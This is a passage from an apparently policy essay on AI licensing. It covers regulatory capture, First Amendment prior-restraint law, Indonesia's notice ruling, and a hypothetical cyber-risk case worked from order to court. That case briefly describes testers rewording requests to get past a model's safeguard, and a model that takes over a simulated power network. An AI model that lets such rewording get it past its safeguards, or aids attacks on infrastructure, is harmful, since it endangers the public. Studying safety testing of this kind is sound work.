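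I therefore expect a licence to improve a company's security and honesty more than the accuracy of anyone's forecast about its next model. Customers might take the licence as proof of more than that and become less careful. The agency could reduce this risk by publishing what it had and had not tested.

### Protection for incumbents

Altman's critics suspected in 2023 that OpenAI wanted a licence because it could afford one. Kapoor and Narayanan shared that concern and called the lobbying for licences regulatory capture, meaning an industry uses its regulator for its own benefit. If only a few companies could build the best models, thousands of applications would share the same security flaws, and those companies would have great influence over what chatbots may talk about.

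How far a licence protects incumbents depends largely on whom it covers. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.2 percent of sales for a company with $10 billion in annual sales and 40 percent for one with $50 million. The FRONTIER Act's July text would spare most small companies because only developers with at least $1 billion of AI spending would need a framework and an audit. ControlAI's data-centre licence would cover much smaller companies. A start-up with 100 modern chips would have to track its hardware and run checks on its customers.

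Exempting small companies is also risky, because as training gets cheaper, a company that has spent $200 million may build a model as dangerous as one from a company that has spent $10 billion. A regulator could exempt small developers from paperwork but keep the power to stop any model that fails a test for a severe danger. This would protect competition better than requiring a full licence from everyone, though a small company would still be less able than Google to survive a 90-day suspension.

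Frontier developers already spend billions on chips and can probably pay for an audit, so a modest licence would add little to the cost of entry. Giving the regulator wide discretion would be a bigger barrier. If it can take as long as it likes, or consults existing developers about what counts as safe, a newcomer may be unable to raise money because investors cannot tell when it will be allowed to sell its products. Fixed deadlines and published tests would help newcomers more than a lower fee.

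The objection also applies to political control. If only five companies were licensed, officials who wanted every popular chatbot to avoid a subject would have only those five to ask.

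## Legal limits on a licensing authority

Officials who license only a handful of companies can put pressure on all of them, and English governments once had this power over printers. The Licensing of the Press Act of 1662 made it illegal to print a book before a licenser had approved it, and it capped the number of master printers at 20. The act was temporary, so Parliament had to keep renewing it. Parliament last did so in 1693, and the House of Commons let the act lapse in 1695.

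The Commons gave mostly practical reasons. Members complained that the printers' guild abused its monopoly, that imported books sat in the customs house waiting for an inspector, and that the act banned "offensive" books without defining the word. Lawyers later turned the result into a principle. In 1769 William Blackstone wrote that liberty of the press means the absence of "previous restraints" on publication, although a court could still punish a printer afterwards.

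American courts call a ban on speech before it takes place a prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional. Readers can judge whether a state was fair to punish a published book because they have seen it, but they never see a book that a licenser refuses, so they cannot tell whether it was dangerous. If an agency holds back an AI model, outsiders likewise cannot test it to see whether the agency was right.

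The presumption has exceptions. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court stopped a state from shutting down a newspaper but said a government could prevent publication of troopships' sailing dates in wartime. Supporters of AI licensing would say that a working method for attacking a power grid is closer to a sailing date than to a newspaper.

### Three American rulings

*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) is the nearest thing to a manual for a lawful licence. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors, who admitted that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned Freedman's conviction because the procedure was too slow and put the work on the wrong side. In an earlier Maryland case, an exhibitor had waited four months for a first court decision and another six for the appeal. The court held that a film censor must:

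- decide within a short, fixed time
- either grant the licence or go to court to stop the showing
- prove to the court that the law does not protect the film
- get a prompt final decision from a judge

In a 1971 case about obscene pictures, the court defined "prompt" for customs officers as 14 days to go to court after a seizure and then 60 days to get a decision. For a developer that replaces its best model every six months, those 74 days would be about two-fifths of a model's time as the developer's best.

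In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that a newspaper could challenge an Ohio city's permit law without first applying for a permit. The law let the mayor grant or refuse yearly permits for newspaper vending boxes on any terms the mayor thought necessary and reasonable. The majority reasoned that a newspaper that needs the mayor's permission every year may soften its coverage of the mayor, and that a court would find it hard to spot a political refusal when the law sets no standard for refusing. An AI developer that needs approval for each new model would have the same reason to be careful about what its chatbot says.

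In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, of offering to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this conduct, if true, violated the First Amendment. A regulator may criticise a group, but may not use its power over licensed companies to punish the group's speech. In July 2025, however, an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from paying damages.

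Even a good rule is hard to enforce when nobody can trace the government pressure. A month after *Vullo*, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court rejected a suit by social media users who said federal officials had pushed platforms to suppress their posts, because the users could not show that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removals. A chatbot user who suspects that a ministry has changed the answers would have even less evidence.

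### Whether a model's release is speech

A court would apply these rules in full only if it treated a model's output, or the publication of its weights, as speech. Barthold's comparison of developers to editors has some support in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it chooses and arranges other people's posts. Salib replies that a developer does not know what its model will tell a user, so the output carries no message from the developer. That reply is less convincing when the developer has deliberately trained the model to give a particular answer, such as a chatbot's position on abortion. It also does not address Barthold's other point, about users' right to receive information.

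Judges have so far avoided deciding in general whether the First Amendment protects AI output. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and the company argued that the chatbot's output was protected. Judge Anne Conway of a federal court in Florida was not prepared to call the output speech at that early stage, though she let the company raise its users' right to receive it. She allowed product-liability claims about defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The Anthropic rulings of 2026 don't settle the question either, because they concerned the company's public statements rather than Claude's output.

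The best precedents for model weights are about software. In 1999 a federal appeals panel in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* held that encryption source code was speech and that the government's export licence for it was a prior restraint without the *Freedman* safeguards. An export order against an AI model would be very similar. But the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules, so the opinion is not binding. Two years later another appeals court, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, agreed that code can be speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban was aimed at what the program did.

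Weights are a harder case than source code. Programmers read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way. Researchers do study weights, though, and publishing them may contribute to science. A safety agency would answer that it objects to the model's ability to break into a hospital's computers, regardless of what anyone learns from the weights.

If an American court accepted that a rule was about function, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. Under this test, the government must have an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech, and must not burden much more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court used the test in January 2025 to uphold the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. The Court assumed without deciding that the law affected protected speech, and accepted the government's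 concern about Chinese access to users' data.

A licensing authority can be compared to a fire inspector at a printing works, who can close the building over faulty wiring, even though this stops the newspaper, but cannot demand to read the next edition before it is printed. Requiring a developer to protect its model weights from theft is like enforcing the wiring rules, whereas requiring a chatbot to give balanced answers about the president is like controlling what the newspaper prints. Requiring a model to refuse to write working malware falls between the two, since malware is text that a computer can also run. A ban on explaining how malware works would be much harder to defend.

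The distinction also affects procedure. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a permit for using a park did not need the full *Freedman* safeguards, because officials did not consider what speakers would say. The city still needed clear standards and court review. A legislature unsure how courts will classify AI could write the *Freedman* safeguards into its licensing law. They might keep the law from being struck down if courts decide that models are speech, and would add little burden otherwise.

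American doctrine does not protect companies in most other countries. Even the European Convention on Human Rights expressly lets states license broadcasters and cinemas, although any restriction on expression must still have a legal basis and be necessary.

### Indonesia's rule on notice

Indonesia's Constitutional Court recently added one safeguard to the government's broad power to block information. Article 40(2b) of the ITE Law lets the government cut access to information with unlawful content, or order an operator to do so, according to a case summary from the DPR, Indonesia's parliament. Journalists challenged the article after the government restricted the internet in Papua, but they lost in 2021.

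A later challenge partly succeeded. In Decision 311/PUU-XXIV/2026, read out on 29 September, the court held that the government must send a digital or written notice, with reasons, before it cuts access. Wisesa reports the court's view that a notice helps affected people learn the basis for the action and challenge it.

This is a real improvement for someone whose post about a forest fire disappears, but it is much weaker than the protection in *Freedman*. Maryland's censors had to take the exhibitor to court, whereas an Indonesian author who gets a notice still has to start a case. A notice is also of little use without time to act on it, and the ministry's decree gives platforms only four hours to remove some content. The ruling also does not seem to cover a service that the ministry blocks for failing to register, since Article 40(2b) is about unlawful content.

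The ministry had not clearly complied with the ruling by late November. It was preparing a public notice mechanism in response but had published no rule or launch date by 14 November, according to *Monitoring figures on social media takedowns in Indonesia*. On 19 November Fifi Aleyda Yahya, a director general at the ministry, said that officials verify content with law-enforcement agencies before cutting access and would review cases if people objected. *Kemkomdigi Terbuka Terima Masukan terkait Pemblokiran Akses Konten* (Sriyono, 2026) reports that Fifi offered to restore wrongly blocked content, but it records no mention of notice beforehand, and a review after an objection is a different safeguard from the one the court ordered.

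Platforms can also limit posts in ways that may fall outside the ruling. SAFEnet and Remotivi, the groups that count removals, recorded two new practices this autumn. Threads repeatedly restricted one user's posts about forest fires to adults, and Meta rejected advertisements about the fires without a clear reason. The groups suspect that the age restriction is based on a separate regulation, PP Tunas. If they are right, officials could reduce a post's audience without using the article that the court interpreted. But nobody has shown that the ministry asked for either measure.

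### Testing the safeguards

A safeguard is worth having if it would have changed the outcome of a real case, and if officials could not easily have used another power to reach the original outcome.

**Narrow criteria** would have limited officials in India, where the 2024 advisory did not define "under-tested". If the law had let them refuse a licence only for a measured ability to cause mass harm, they would have had no ground to object to a chatbot's answer about Prime Minister Modi. In Indonesia, deleting the clause on content that causes unrest would achieve less, because the ITE Law would still let officials act against anything they consider unlawful.

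**A ban on viewpoint conditions** is necessary but easy to evade. American broadcasting law has forbidden the FCC to censor since 1934, but the commission's chairman still threatened stations over Jimmy Kimmel's show. This ban would have helped the broadcaster Nexstar in court, but Nexstar had little reason to sue while it was waiting for the commission to approve its merger.

**Published reasons** would probably have shortened the dispute over Fable 5, because Anthropic could have answered them at once with its tests of weaker models. In the supply-chain case, Judge Lin drew much of her evidence of retaliation from a written memorandum. Published reasons are less useful when officials can invent plausible ones. *Novaya Gazeta* lost its registration over a missing document, which was a clear reason but almost certainly not the real one.

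**Time limits** prevent officials from blocking an application by never ruling on it. They would have helped Maryland's film exhibitors, and would matter even more for a product that is out of date in months. The agency can still refuse an application on the last day or keep asking for more information. The law could address repeated requests by allowing only one, after which the deadline keeps running.

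Making a licensing authority independent gives it only limited protection from political control. The FCC is formally independent and its members serve fixed terms, but in February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their important regulations to the White House for review. A regulator with its own budget and members from several parties would be harder to direct, but the Kimmel case shows that independence offers little protection when the chairman shares the president's aims.

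**Court review** helps most when it is early. The West African court's ruling on Nigeria's suspension of Twitter came too late to help the people who had lost access. If the suspension had needed a judge's approval after two weeks, it might have ended 200 days earlier, provided the government obeyed the judge. Review helps much less where the government controls the judges, as in Russia.

**Expiry dates** force someone to decide again. England's press licensing ended because its law expired, though only after several renewals. If Indonesia had needed a new order every 90 days during its 11-year block of Reddit, the ministry would have had to justify the block more than 40 times. It might have signed every renewal without much thought, so each one should require new evidence and preferably a judge's approval.

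All seven can fail if officials use a different power, as the Commerce Department did when it used export law against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A licensing statute could prevent this by making its own procedure the only way to halt a model for safety reasons, but it could not easily stop a president from cancelling contracts, starting a tax investigation or calling a chief executive.

Officials can also favour a company by not enforcing the law against it. After the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and kept extending that instruction for about a year. Safeguards that apply only to licence refusals would not prevent this kind of favouritism. Publishing the reasons for approvals, waivers and extensions would at least let competitors see who had received special treatment.

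### A cyber risk, from order to court

Suppose a law lets an agency hold back a model for 14 days if tests show that it would make serious cyberattacks substantially easier than existing tools do. To hold the model back longer, the agency must persuade a judge. No order can last more than 90 days without new evidence.

The agency tests a new model on a copy of a power company's network. The model takes control in 12 of 40 attempts, compared with 1 of 40 for the best model already on sale. If the two were equally capable, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1 time in 500.

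- **Day 1:** The agency orders the developer not to release the model. It publishes a short explanation and gives the developer the test results in confidence. The developer may keep testing and repairing the model.
- **Day 6:** The developer adds a safeguard, and the model fails all 40 attempts. The agency's testers reword their requests and succeed in six of 40.
- **Day 14:** The agency has to lift the order or go to court, so it files its case.
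- **Day 24:** A judge holds a closed hearing with lawyers who have security clearance and an expert whom neither side chose. The agency has to prove both the danger and the need for the order.
- **Day 35:** The judge keeps the ban on public release but lets electricity companies use the model to look for flaws in their own systems. A version of the ruling without the technical details is published the same day.
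- **Day 80:** A new safeguard holds the testers to one success in 40, the same as the model already on sale, and the agency lifts the order.

The developer loses almost 12 weeks of public sales, and the power companies get more than six weeks to make repairs. But 40 is a small sample, and with only one success in it, the true rate could be several times higher. No test will remove this uncertainty, so the judge has to decide how much of it the law allows.

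Now suppose the agency's real complaint is that the model is rude about the president. It can issue the first order with a vague reference to cyber risk, and the public loses the model for two weeks. On day 14, the agency has no test results to show a judge. The rules would have limited the abuse to two weeks without preventing it, and that could still be too long if an election fell within that time.

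### Urgent dangers and secret evidence

Critics of such a procedure can reply that a dangerous model may cause harm long before day 35. Smith suggests that speed may be the most important quality of an AI regulator, and expects models to show abilities and weaknesses after release that testers missed. Publishing evidence can also be dangerous, because an agency that explains exactly how a jailbreak works also teaches attackers how to use it.

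Courts already have ways to deal with both problems. A federal judge can issue a temporary order without hearing the other side, normally for up to 14 days. Under American surveillance law, the attorney general can approve emergency wiretaps of suspected foreign agents at once but must apply to a court within seven days. An AI agency could have a similar power to act first and prove its case soon afterwards. Courts can also rule quickly. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers 15 days after a judge first stopped *The New York Times* from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War.

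Judges in that case heard some of the evidence in private. A Wisconsin judge did the same in 1979, when the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from describing how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge blocked the article for six months, until the government dropped the case because a newspaper had printed similar information. An agency trying to hold back a model would face the same difficulty if an equally capable open-weight model appeared abroad. Smith suggests the Energy Department as a possible licensing authority, which has one advantage here because the department already handles nuclear secrets.

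Closed hearings have a poor record when only the government takes part. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's secret applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. The judges who approved them heard from no one representing Page. A developer's lawyers and technical experts with security clearances would have a much better chance of catching a mistake about the developer's model, which is a good reason to admit them to closed hearings.

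Open weights justify the strongest emergency power because nobody can recall them once they are published. If an agency wrongly delays publication by two weeks, the developer can still publish on the fifteenth day. A judge could therefore reasonably accept weaker evidence for the first 14 days of a delay than for the next 76.
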